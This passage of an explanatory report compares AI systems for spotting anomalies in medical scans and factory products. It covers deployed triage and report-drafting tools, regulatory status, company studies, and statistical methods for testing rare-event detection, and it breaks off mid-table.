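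It scored 70.24, compared with 65.46 for the next team and 59.80 for the baseline. These scores combine the area under the curve with a stricter version that covers only low false-alarm rates, so 70.24 doesn't mean the system found 70% of the faults. More than a hundred of the 175 entries scored below the baseline.

Despite the overall win, the second microphone helped some machines much more than others. In development tests using the BEATs encoder without further training on machine sounds, it raised the score for valves from 69.68 to 93.39 and for slide rails from 64.42 to 69.59. The scores for the other five machines changed by less than one point, and four of them fell. After further training on machine sounds, the second microphone helped more machines.

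A factory also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, and the official ranking doesn't reflect how well entrants chose theirs. According to the DCASE results, the entry in 29th place flagged every recording. At its chosen threshold, the winning entry found only 47% of the anomalies in toy drones and 46% of those in sanders. For the blower and dust collector it found all of them, but only 61% of its alarms were correct. Half the test recordings were anomalous, so it also flagged about 65% of the normal ones. On a line where faults are rare, false alarms would make up a much larger share of all alarms.

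Even these results come from fairly controlled conditions. The organisers recorded the machines in a laboratory and played factory or suburban noise through loudspeakers, and for some machines they simulated the mixture of machine sound and noise.

The same method can serve as an end-of-line test, where a finished motor or gearbox runs beside a microphone before it ships. A new product variant would then be a change of conditions, even if the room stayed the same. Time is also an obstacle, because a station with half a second per part can't collect a six-second recording. Listening therefore suits slower lines or products that already have to run in their final test.

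### Dictating a report

Radiologists have dictated reports for decades, and speech recognition now writes many of them down. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{\text{wrong words} + \text{missing words} + \text{added words}}{\text{words actually spoken}}$$

*Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (Atiku, Owolanke and Olakotan, 2026) reviews 32 studies of clinical dictation and automatic note-taking. In radiology, studies found errors in 22% to nearly 50% of reports. The review covers publications from 2008 onwards, so this range includes results from some very old software.

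These numbers are easy to misread because a word error rate is different from the share of notes with at least one error. One study of dictated notes found a word error rate of 7.4% before editing. That is about seven errors in every hundred words, so nearly every note of that length would contain at least one, even though 7.4% sounds much better than 22%. Atiku and colleagues list 71% for emergency departments among the word error rates, although their introduction gives it as the share of notes with at least one error.

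Dangerous errors often involve only a word or so. Common ones in radiology include swapping left and right and writing "one" for "none", which can add a lesion to the report of a clear scan. If "four millimetres" becomes "fourteen", a patient may be sent for a biopsy of a nodule that needed at most a routine check.

*A Controlled Single-Speaker Evaluation of Ambient Voice Technologies' Speech-to-Text Function* gives better evidence on newer systems, though its material was surgical. Eight systems transcribed the same 100 narrated cases. The share of transcripts with at least one clinically significant error ranged from 30% for a version of GPT-4o Transcribe to 68% for both Amazon Medical Transcribe and Dragon Medical One. Dragon made fewer errors in total than Amazon (3,818 against 4,147) but more clinically significant ones (177 against 145), so a hospital that compared them on word error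 rate alone could easily pick the more dangerous system.

Software can also check the finished text. *RadCLARE* describes a checker for radiology reports. The share of finalised reports containing an error of meaning fell from 4.19% before its introduction to 0.85% afterwards. The comparison covers more than 1.4 million reports, but they come from different periods, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The figures also don't separate dictation errors from other errors.

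To find errors, a checker that reads only text depends on the report contradicting itself or sounding odd. *RadCoT*, which tests another such checker, includes 1,170 errors, of which 230 are contradictions between a report's detailed findings and its summary. If dictation drops the "no" before a condition in the findings but the summary still describes a normal scan, a text checker has a good chance of catching the error. If the report mentions the condition only once, the altered sentence may look ordinary.

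### One missing word

Suppose a radiologist looks at a normal chest X-ray and says "no pneumothorax", meaning no air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. If the speech recognition software drops the "no", the transcript will record a pneumothorax, which can be an emergency.

If a transcript wrongly reports a pneumothorax, an agent that only arranges dictation into a template will copy the error into the draft report. But if the agent also runs an image classifier that never receives the transcript, and the classifier gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.03, the agent can detect the conflict. It can then return the sentence and the recording to the radiologist, who can correct the error in seconds.

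The same tools can fail if the agent uses them in a different order. An agent that reads the transcript first might ask a vision-language model how large the pneumothorax is, which implies that there is one. False hints turned some of RadAgent's correct answers into wrong ones in the same way, and a misleading referral letter could do so too. If the model supplies a size, the agent appears to have two sources for the finding, but the second only repeats the first. A majority vote would make this worse, because the transcript and the model's answer would outvote the classifier.

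The agent could also run a second speech recogniser on the recording. This would help if the first recogniser had dropped the word, but not if the radiologist had started recording too late. In that case, the image is the only one of these channels that can expose the error.

Checking every report against the image can produce many false alarms. In an example with invented rates, 100 of 10,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, and the radiologist is always right. Dictation drops the "no" from "no pneumothorax" in one of every thousand normal reports, which makes about ten errors. The classifier flags 90% of the real cases and passes 95% of the normal ones. The agent would catch about nine of the ten errors, but it would also raise false alarms on about 500 correct reports, and radiologists might soon start dismissing its alerts.

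If the agent checked only the transcripts that report a pneumothorax, it would still catch about nine errors, and only about ten correct reports would raise a conflict. This is a much better trade-off, but the agent would miss the opposite error, in which an extra "no" hides a real pneumothorax.

### Few tested agents combine image, sound and text

Very few public tests cover an agent that combines images, sound and speech. The DCASE task tests detectors on sound alone, and tests of dictation software compare transcripts with what the speaker said, without using the image.

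DMAIC-IAD's developers describe it as handling four kinds of industrial data, but they did not test it on sound. *Plan First, Judge Later, Run Better* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on tables, time series, graphs (networks of linked items) and images. A sound recording is technically a time series, but the two series in the test hold readings from computer servers and a water-treatment plant. The "industrial" label is also too broad, since the tables contain medical data and one of the graphs comes from emails at the energy company Enron.

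The system builds a detector for each dataset, following the stages of DMAIC, a quality-improvement method (define, measure, analyse, improve, control). One agent searches the literature and writes a procedure, another examines the data, and a third proposes ten plans. A small model then scores the plans without running them, based on the results of 200 earlier plans, and a final agent writes and runs the code for the best one. Each dataset contains only one kind of data, so the system never has to settle a disagreement between, say, a picture and a sensor reading of the same part.

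Yu and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 37.76% over two other agent systems. AD-AGENT handles tables, time series and graphs, and AutoIAD handles only images, so each dataset has only one system for comparison. On the water-treatment data, the area under the curve rose from 58 to 84, a relative gain of 44.8%. Across all eight datasets, the average rose from about 63 to 83. The eight relative gains average about 35%, slightly below the published figure.

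The results also vary widely, from a gain of 86.4% on the Enron emails to a loss of about 4% on images of tiles. On one of the medical tables, a standard method outscored DMAIC-IAD, 96.83 to 96.17. None of this is evidence that combining several channels improves a decision.

The broadest claim in medical imaging comes from a manufacturer's press release. United Imaging Intelligence (2026) says that its uAI HubAgent coordinates dozens of specialised medical agents and that the models behind it cover medical imaging, vision, language and speech. The release contains no test results or explanation of what the agent does with speech. According to the small print, not all the AI applications presented have European or US clearance.

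## Which systems are in use, and how much do they do on their own?

The systems that hospitals and factories use every day mostly do one narrow job, such as flagging an urgent scan or stopping a production line when a part looks wrong. Systems that draft whole radiology reports handle tens of thousands of scans a day in the United States, but only as part of research. Agents that trace the cause of a defect are at an earlier stage, and most figures about them are their makers' estimates.

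| System | What it does | Type | Role of people | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a2z triage software at SimonMed | Flags urgent abdominal CT scans | Image classifier | A radiologist reads every scan | Routine use, still expanding |
| Cognita's models and Aidoc's First Read | Draft reports on X-rays and CT scans | Vision-language models | A radiologist edits and signs every report | Research use |
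| Fraunhofer IZM's circuit-board inspection | Describes defects and their likely causes | Vision-language model with reference lookup | Researchers ran the test | Laboratory demonstration |
| NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint | Investigates failed boards | Agents | Each factory chooses which decisions an operator reviews | Early access |
| GE Appliances' cameras | Stop part of an assembly line | Probably image classifiers | Staff respond after the stop | Routine use |

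### Flagging urgent scans

SimonMed runs more than 180 imaging centres in ten US states. In December 2026, it announced that software from a2z Radiology AI was already checking its live CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, and that all its CT sites would get the software. The software examines a scan before a radiologist opens it. If it flags an urgent problem, the radiologist can read that scan sooner.

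According to a2z Radiology AI (2026), its software covers 26 findings across three products, all cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The first product flags seven conditions, including a blocked small bowel and free air in the abdomen (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*). Free air can mean that the bowel has a hole in it.

A radiologist still reads every scan, flagged or not. If the software misses a blocked bowel, the patient waits as long as they would have without it, and a false alarm makes another patient wait slightly longer. These errors are less dangerous than those of a system that replaces the radiologist's reading, but Palmer (2026), in *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*, reports that many detection and triage tools have failed in practice because radiologists had to check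 too many alerts. SimonMed's announcement contains no figures for misses or false alarms.

SimonMed does have figures on speed for a different system, which flags fractures. SimonMed (2026) compared reporting times for more than 510,000 X-rays, from before the system arrived in 2022 to its full integration in 2025. The average time to a finished report fell by 83.8% for X-rays showing a fracture, from about two days to under eight hours. Reports on X-rays without a fracture also became faster, although moving fractures to the front of the queue should have delayed them. SimonMed was therefore probably reading X-rays faster overall, and the flags may explain only part of the improvement.

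### Drafting reports

A system that writes drafts does more than one that only raises a flag, because it describes the whole image. Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the large US practice Radiology Partners, runs Cognita, which makes vision-language models for this. Mosaic says the models analyse the current scan, the previous one and the patient's clinical details, then write observations. The radiologist confirms, edits or rejects these, and other software assembles the report. As described, the models don't choose tools or plan further steps, so they aren't agents in the sense used here.

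By 22 October 2026 Cognita's models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million exams and were adding more than 37,000 a day. Radiology Partners' network reads over 55 million exams a year, or about 150,000 a day, so roughly a quarter of its exams now start with an AI draft. The drafting is done under a research protocol meant to support an application for FDA authorisation. Palmer reports that companies can't sell such tools in the US until the FDA authorises them.

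Mosaic also sells reporting software that is easy to confuse with these models. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Mosaic Reporting Passes 100,000 Daily Radiology Reports* describes the software, which is in routine use. The radiologist dictates the findings, and the software sorts them into a structured report and drafts the summary. A hospital that hears about "100,000 AI-assisted reports a day" could miss that a person interpreted most of those images without a draft from Cognita.

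Product names can also mislead. HOPPR's Presto Agent, which went on sale in June 2026, seems to be a fixed workflow rather than an agent. According to Imaging Technology News' *HOPPR Launches Presto to Help Simplify Draft Reporting in Radiology Workflows* (2026), it takes findings from AI models that the practice has selected and puts them into the radiologist's template.

Aidoc's First Read also drafts reports, and research sites already use it. Palmer reports that Hartford HealthCare, an Aidoc customer, planned to try it in emergency departments and intensive care units from the summer of 2026. Hartford's chief clinical innovation officer spoke of giving it to the clinicians there. If they get it, a doctor who isn't a radiologist might act on a draft before a radiologist has checked it, and the radiologist's signature would come too late to prevent a mistake.

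### What a Breakthrough designation means

Cognita's chest X-ray model received the FDA's Breakthrough Device designation in March 2026, and First Read received it in June. As Palmer explains, the designation gives a company regular contact with the FDA, more flexible trial designs where appropriate, and priority review. Despite its name, it isn't an award for performance, and it doesn't allow the company to sell the device. The FDA doesn't usually disclose why a device qualified.

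Nearly 1,300 products have the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation. Only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation, according to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a press release from a company whose draft-writing software received the designation in November. Some of the rest were presumably designated too recently to have finished the process, which can be quick. Aidoc's abdominal triage software received the designation in September 2025 and FDA clearance by the following June, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

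First Read's designation is also narrower than the planned product. Palmer says the designation covers four life-threatening findings, while *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a tool that would report on more than 100.

Neither company had announced authorisation by the end of November 2026. Mosaic's press release of 11 November labels Cognita's models investigational and not for sale in the US, and Aidoc still called First Read investigational on 30 November. In September, the FDA cleared a related but more limited product from DeepHealth, which marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, 2026).

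In Europe, companies can already sell some AI tools that help draft radiology reports. a2z Radiology AI received EU certification in November for a2z-Drafter, which looks for 182 findings on CT scans of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis. It produces a list of findings that the hospital's reporting software can turn into draft text. The doctor must still review the entire scan independently.

A fixed list is easier to test than free text. a2z says it evaluated each finding separately against criteria set in advance. Louis Blankemeier, Cognita's chief executive, told Palmer that testing every finding a free-text draft might contain would be infeasible. Each finding also includes details such as location, severity and change since the last scan, any of which can be wrong. Eun Kyoung Hong, a Stanford radiology professor who has evaluated more than ten draft-writing models, told Palmer that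 the models are generally weak at measuring and precisely locating findings.

### Mosaic's study of 237,905 exams

The largest set of results on draft reports comes from Mosaic itself, which describes them as preliminary findings from an internal study. Its researchers ran Cognita's models on 237,905 exams that radiologists had already interpreted without AI, then compared the drafts with the original reports for 50 conditions. Panels of US board-certified radiologists reviewed a random subset of the cases in which the draft, the original report or both mentioned one of the conditions. The reviewers didn't know whether a finding came from the model or the radiologist.

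The main result is the "enhanced detection rate", which measures how many real findings the models added. Mosaic's press release contains no formula, but some of the rates exceed 100%, so the comparison must be with the number that radiologists found, along these lines:

$$\text{enhanced detection rate} = \frac{\text{confirmed findings in the AI draft only}}{\text{confirmed findings in the original report}}$$

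Mosaic found a rate of about 73% for fractures on head CT, meaning that for every 100 real fractures radiologists reported, the drafts contained about another 73.

| Exams | Number of exams | Conditions | Average rate | Range across conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 71,707 | 35 | 40.9% | 5.2% to 109.6% |
| Chest X-ray | 100,000 | 10 | 43.4% | 12.7% to 57.5% |
| Bone, joint and abdominal X-ray | 66,198 | 5 | 23.9% | 6.8% to 45.8% |

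Rates for individual conditions included 50.4% for pancreatic masses on CT and 57.5% for lung nodules or masses on chest X-ray. A rate of 40% means that for every 100 abnormalities radiologists reported, the models found another 40, so the radiologists missed at least 40 out of 140, or 29%. Mosaic's overall average of about 40% matches what you get by giving all 50 conditions equal weight, so a rare condition with a handful of extra findings affects the average as much as a common one.

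The rate does not count false alarms. A program that reported a fracture on every head CT would get the highest possible score, because it would report every fracture the radiologists had missed. The rate ignores abnormalities that the radiologist found and the model missed. It also leaves out abnormalities that both missed, because the panels reviewed only cases in which the radiologist or the model had reported something.

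A smaller test at Northwell Health, a US hospital network, shows why the omissions matter. *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* (Russo) describes how researchers ran an Aidoc classifier on 3,856 brain scans, hid its alerts from the radiologists, and had independent specialists judge the disagreements. The classifier found 55 aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) that were absent from the radiologists' reports. Including them would have increased the number detected by 39%, which is very close to Mosaic's average for CT. But that figure doesn't account for the 46 false alarms among the classifier's 101 additional findings, or the 30 aneurysms that the radiologists found and it missed.

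Mosaic's study fills part of this gap with ratings of whole reports. Reviewers judged 91.2% of the chest X-ray drafts error-free, compared with 83.0% of the original reports. For bone, joint and abdominal X-rays, 3.7% of the drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5% of the originals. These results are encouraging because a model that constantly invented findings would score badly. For CT, the press release gives no percentages, describing error rates only as "comparable to or lower than" those of the original reports. None of the ratings separates false alarms from misses, so a hospital still can't work out how many false findings its radiologists would have to remove.

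Mosaic also measured speed during research use in clinics. Radiologists who had read at least 50 exams with drafts became more than 27% more efficient on CT and 31% on X-rays, compared with their own earlier work. If "efficient" means exams read per hour, these gains correspond to about 21% and 24% less time per exam. The comparison has no control group, so some of the gain could come from greater familiarity with the system or from Mosaic's new dictation software, which many of the practice's radiologists had recently started using. The 50-exam requirement may also exclude people who tried the drafts, disliked them and stopped.

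Mosaic, Cognita and the practice that supplied the radiologists all belong to Radiology Partners, which has a strong financial interest in the result. Blinding the reviewers helps, but the company chose the 50 conditions and decided what to publish. An independent group could repeat the comparison on another practice's scans and publish the false alarms for each condition.

### Does a draft improve the signed report?

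A good draft doesn't guarantee a good report, because the radiologist may delete a correct finding or overlook something they would have noticed without a draft to rely on. For patients, the important comparison is between reports radiologists signed with the software's help and reports they signed without it.

Aidoc has begun to make this comparison in a preliminary study of more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, described in Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). Independent specialists graded the reports without knowing which radiologists had used First Read. On CT, they found discrepancies in 2.4% of reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. On chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

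Aidoc presents these as reductions of 45% and 31%. That is about 20 fewer discrepancies per thousand CT reports and 15 fewer per thousand chest X-ray reports, which would still be a worthwhile improvement. But these are a company's early results, and the comparison is fair only if the two groups of cases were equally difficult. If radiologists tended to use First Read on simpler scans, those reports would have fewer discrepancies even if the drafts made no difference.

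Results may also vary between practices. SimonMed tested an investigational chest X-ray model trained on more than 5 million images and reports. On SimonMed's own patients, the model detected 62.6% of lung nodules. After the researchers trained it further on 150,000 local exams, it detected 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity.

### Investigating a faulty board

In factories, the equivalent of a draft report is a description of the defect and its cause. Karim Shousha, a master's student at the German research institute Fraunhofer IZM, built a system that does this for circuit boards. According to Fraunhofer IZM's *AI in SMD assembly*, the system combines two inspections that factories usually keep separate, one of the solder paste before the components go on and one of the assembled board. The combined data can show, for example, that a component moved because the paste was badly printed.

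The system uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small vision-language model that a factory can run on its own computers. This matters to contract manufacturers, who often don't want to send customers' designs to a cloud service. Before the model analyses a board, the software retrieves industry standards, the board's design files and process data. Because the software always retrieves this material first, the system is closer to a vision-language model given reference material than to an agent that decides what to investigate.

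Shousha tested the system on ten small boards with deliberate errors, on a prototype line at the institute. It detected the defects and described their type and position. All ten boards were faulty, so the test didn't measure how often the system would reject a good one. The published picture of a marked-up board shows the output of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model, rather than that of the recommended model. These results aren't evidence about a working factory, and Fraunhofer IZM presents live monitoring as a future possibility.

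NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint, the design behind the circuit-board example in the first section, uses actual agents. A manager agent built on a language model interprets the task and delegates it to agents that reinspect the board, arrange its rework and search machine data for the cause. NVIDIA says that developers must request early access and that it demonstrated the robot agent with simulation software.

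Manufacturers are adopting parts of the design. Foxconn, which assembles electronics for other companies, has connected hundreds of agents to sensors and machines in a system that NVIDIA describes as running alongside live production. Foxconn forecasts that finding root causes will take 80% less time and that machine failures will fall by 10%, but faster answers are useful only if they are correct. Siemens uses agents built with the blueprint at its factory in Erlangen to plan rush orders, not to inspect products. NVIDIA claims cost savings of up to 20% there.

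NVIDIA's *Pegatron scales factory operations with visual AI digital twins* reports that a vision-language system at Kinsus, which makes the base layers for computer chips, raised the accuracy of defect analysis from 76% to nearly 95%. If the tests were comparable, errors fell by almost four fifths. But "accuracy" could refer to finding defects, naming them or explaining them, and a customer story on a supplier's website is a poor substitute for a test that counts misses and false alarms separately.

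### Acting before a person looks

One of the simplest factory systems also has the most immediate power. At a GE Appliances plant in Georgia, cameras watch ovens on the assembly line. According to NPR's *It can outthink me*, if a camera spots an anomaly such as the wrong gasket, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music until staff come to fix the problem. NPR doesn't describe the model, but the task needs only an image classifier connected to a switch.

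Stopping first makes sense here because a wrong gasket may mean that the next fifty ovens will have the same fault, whereas staff can restart the line after a mistaken stop. Still, Bill Good, the company's vice president of manufacturing, says a halted line costs $300 to $500 a minute. He also estimates that the company saves $1.5 million to $2 million a year for each percentage point it gains on a measure of manufacturing performance. On those figures, 3,000 to 6,700 minutes of needless stops a year would cancel a one-point gain. Over 250 working days, that is a total of only 12 to 27 minutes a day across the company's nine plants.

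NPR's article has no figures for false stops or missed faults. Good's savings also come from many changes besides the cameras, including AI-generated reports that show managers each morning where problems are and how to solve them. GE Appliances could publish better numbers, since it already tracks which appliances go to the repair bay and why.

In healthcare, the most independent agents mostly do work that doesn't involve reading images. Rowland Illing, chief medical officer at Amazon Web Services, gave two examples at a conference covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Agentic AI is off the leash*. In Finland, several counties use BeeHealthy to handle appointments, patient identification and consent without human involvement. In Portugal, UpHill has assessed the urgency of more than 40,000 calls to the national health line, and nurses review its decisions. Among systems that do read scans, Vara's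 breast-screening software is unusually independent. A European certification in September 2026 allows it to report normal mammograms without a radiologist's review, according to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*.

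## How much testing does it take to show that a system is reliable?

Software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist, as Vara's may now do in Europe, needs strong evidence that it rarely misses a cancer. That evidence is slow to collect because few people screened have cancer, so a test can include thousands of cases and still leave the miss rate largely unknown. Factories have the same difficulty because defects are rare.

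### What rarity does to the numbers

The two examples below are illustrative, with invented rates.

| | Screening exams | Factory parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Abnormal cases | 60 cancers | 500 defects |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 99% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.5% |
| Correct detections | 54 | 495 |
| Misses | 6 | 5 |
| False alarms | 497 | about 5,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | about 1 in 10 | about 1 in 11 |

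The last row follows from the other rates:

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

The factory system makes both kinds of error at a tenth of the hospital system's rate, but its flags are slightly less likely to be correct because defects are twelve times rarer than cancers. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a program that flagged nothing would be right on 99.4% of the exams and 99.95% of the parts.

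From the same 10,000 exams, the hospital would know the false-alarm rate to within about 0.4 percentage points either way, because 9,940 of the exams are normal. It would know the sensitivity only to within about 8 points, since that estimate rests on just 60 cancers.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system misses none of the abnormal cases in a test. If its true miss rate is $p$, and each case is independent of the others, the chance of getting through $n$ abnormal cases without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. The highest miss rate still reasonably compatible with that result is the one that makes the chance 5%:

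$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. So if a system misses nothing in $n$ abnormal cases, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about $3/n$.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting no complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with 60 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above 5%, but not one of 3%. They give the rule for samples of more than 30, so the ten faulty circuit boards in the Fraunhofer IZM demonstration need the exact calculation. It gives an upper limit of 26% for the miss rate, which means a system that misses one faulty board in five could still have passed.

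To show that its miss rate is below 0.1%, a system has to check about 3,000 abnormal cases without missing any. At the prevalences in the two examples, finding that many cases would take about 500,000 exams or 6 million parts. A factory line making two parts a second would produce enough parts in five weeks of continuous running, but a screening centre that does 100 exams a day would need almost 14 years.

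Even that is optimistic, because the requirement rises to about 4,700 abnormal cases if the system misses one, and to about 6,300 if it misses two. A system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the allowed rate, would still miss at least one case in 78% of tests with 3,000 abnormal cases. Testers also have to know which cases were abnormal. If the factory rechecked 10,000 randomly chosen parts that its system had passed, it would most likely find none of the five missed defects.

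The test cases also have to be independent of each other and typical of those the system will handle in use. Three thousand photographs of the same twenty scratched parts are closer to twenty independent cases than to three thousand.

### Enriched test sets

Testers usually keep the test small by collecting abnormal cases on purpose. A device summary hosted by Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, describes a test of dental software on 379 X-rays. Of these, 190 showed at least one dark area at the root of a tooth, which can be a sign of infection, and 189 showed none. A random sample might have needed far more X-rays to include 190 abnormal ones.

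On its own, the software had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 82.2%, and about 83% of its flags in the test were correct. If, hypothetically, only 5% of a dentist's X-rays showed such an area, about 21% of its flags would be correct. Sensitivity and specificity can carry over from an enriched test set to ordinary work, but the share of correct flags can't, because it depends on how common such areas are.

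Even the measured sensitivity applies to future cases only if the collected cases resemble them. Developers often find abnormal cases by searching old reports, which don't mention cancers that every radiologist overlooked. This leaves the test set with too many obvious cancers.

People also behave differently when abnormal cases are common. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal workload over nine months, under fictitious names. Cancer remained at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed an average of 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in routine work were found by all six readers.

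Besides prevalence, the two settings differed in that the laboratory readers knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists thought the cases in routine work came from real patients. Whatever the cause, a laboratory test can make unaided radiologists look much better than they are in routine work.

A classifier with a fixed threshold doesn't have this weakness, because it gives an image the same score whatever came before it. But most hospitals will use the classifier together with a radiologist, and an enriched test can make the pair look better or worse than they would be in routine work. During the test, the radiologist misses fewer cases, so the software has fewer to catch, but the radiologist may also take its flags more seriously than they would after a morning of false alarms.

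Enriched sets are still useful. *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection* found that readers' test scores were related to later changes in how many cancers they detected in practice. According to DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, the FDA considers enriched sets useful for stress testing, provided that the designers guard against bias.

### How hospitals test

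In a multi-reader study, several radiologists read the same scans both with the software and without it. Comparing each reader's two sets of results removes much of the effect of differences in skill between readers. In a crossover design, some readers start with the software and others without it, and they swap after a gap long enough for them to forget the scans.

The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives advice on testing software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. For some of these products, the maker must show that the software improves the performance of the people reading the images, so good results from the software alone aren't enough. The result can depend on factors such as how many marks appear and whether the radiologist sees them during the first reading or only afterwards. The FDA also accepts trials in real clinics, but warns that they may be impractical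 when a disease is very rare.

Reader studies can be small. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI* lists one in which 10 readers assessed 54 scans with and without Brainomix's stroke software. That makes 1,080 readings, but adding readers can't show how well the software helps with a type of stroke that none of the scans contains. Small studies also give imprecise estimates. In the pilot study *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, one group of radiologists had a sensitivity of 72.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 59% to 85%.

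A prospective trial follows new patients as they receive care. Many such trials aim to show non-inferiority, which means the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. The best example in imaging is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its main result. The AI was a classifier, not an agent. Its output determined whether one or two radiologists read each exam, and it marked suspicious areas for them.

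The main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Some of them were visible at screening and others grew later. Counting them can reveal abnormalities that both the radiologist and the model missed, which Mosaic's study of draft reports had no way to find.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The trial had set a margin of 20%, and the upper end of the interval was only just below the resulting limit of 1.20. The trial was large, but this comparison is based on only about 175 interval cancers.

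Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity is encouraging but harder to interpret than the interval cancer results, because a system can also raise sensitivity by finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that software can safely report normal exams without a radiologist.

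The trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published this result in January 2026. Few suppliers of AI agents will leave a product unchanged for that long.

### How factories test

Factories start with the inspection itself. In measurement system analysis, engineers estimate how much of the variation in their results comes from the parts and how much from the act of measuring them. Several inspectors measure the same parts several times. Repeatability is the variation when one inspector measures the same part again, and reproducibility is the variation between inspectors. For independent sources of variation, the variances add up:

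$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \sigma^2_{\text{parts}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeatability}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reproducibility}}$$

Suppose the height of a connector pin has a standard deviation of 10 micrometres between parts, 3 between repeated measurements of the same part, and 4 between inspectors. The last two combine to give a measurement error of 5 micrometres, or 45% of the total standard deviation of 11.2. Under a common guideline in the car industry, a measurement system is acceptable below 10% and unacceptable above 30%, so this one would fail.

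Repeating a test of inspection software means loading the part into the station again and taking a new picture. A classifier will normally give the same image file the same score, so rerunning the file doesn't show how a slightly different angle or a dimmer lamp would affect the result.

When the result is accept or reject, engineers measure agreement with kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

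Suppose two inspectors check the same 1,000 boards. Each rejects 20, but only 10 of these are the same boards, so they agree on 98% of the boards. Two people who each rejected 2% at random would agree 96.08% of the time, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.49. The team in the DMAIC-Bench case had about the same kappa before it rewrote its accept-and-reject criteria.

Inspectors can agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still be wrong. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* makes the same point about doctors' diagnoses. A factory can sometimes check whether its inspectors are right by cutting a part open or running it until it fails, but hospitals rarely have that option.

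For cracks, scratches and other flaws that vary in size, a single figure for sensitivity hides too much. Engineers instead plot a probability-of-detection curve, which shows the chance of finding a flaw of size $a$. A common form is

$$\text{POD}(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 \ln a)}}$$

where $b_0$ and $b_1$ come from fitting the curve to test results. An invented camera system might find 16% of scratches 0.1 mm long, 50% at 0.2 mm, 90% at 0.5 mm and 98% at 1 mm. Its supplier could truthfully report a sensitivity of 98% from a test on 1 mm scratches, while a customer whose process mostly makes 0.2 mm scratches would miss half of them. Hospitals could ask for the same curve for lung nodules.

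Engineers often quote the smallest flaw that a system finds at least 90% of the time, with 95% confidence. One simple way to show this for a given size is to test the system on 29 flaws of that size and have it find them all, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 5%. This is the rule of three again, with a much less demanding target. This measure leaves out false alarms, which need their own test on good parts.

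### What agents add

All these methods can be used on agents, but an agent may give a different answer when it examines the same image again. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models on two sets of tasks, running each task five times. Where they could, they turned off the deliberate randomness in how the models choose words, but the results still varied. They attribute this to causes such as rounding differences and the load on the supplier's servers. Agents often solved a task in some runs but failed it in others. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The tasks were general research and customer service, so the exact scores don't apply to scans or circuit boards.

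Two agents can have the same average score over repeated runs but very different patterns of success and failure. Bluethgen and colleagues recommend distinguishing these patterns with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Both agents in this illustration are right 90% of the time.

| Pattern of errors | Right at least once in five runs | Right in all five runs |
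|---|---|---|
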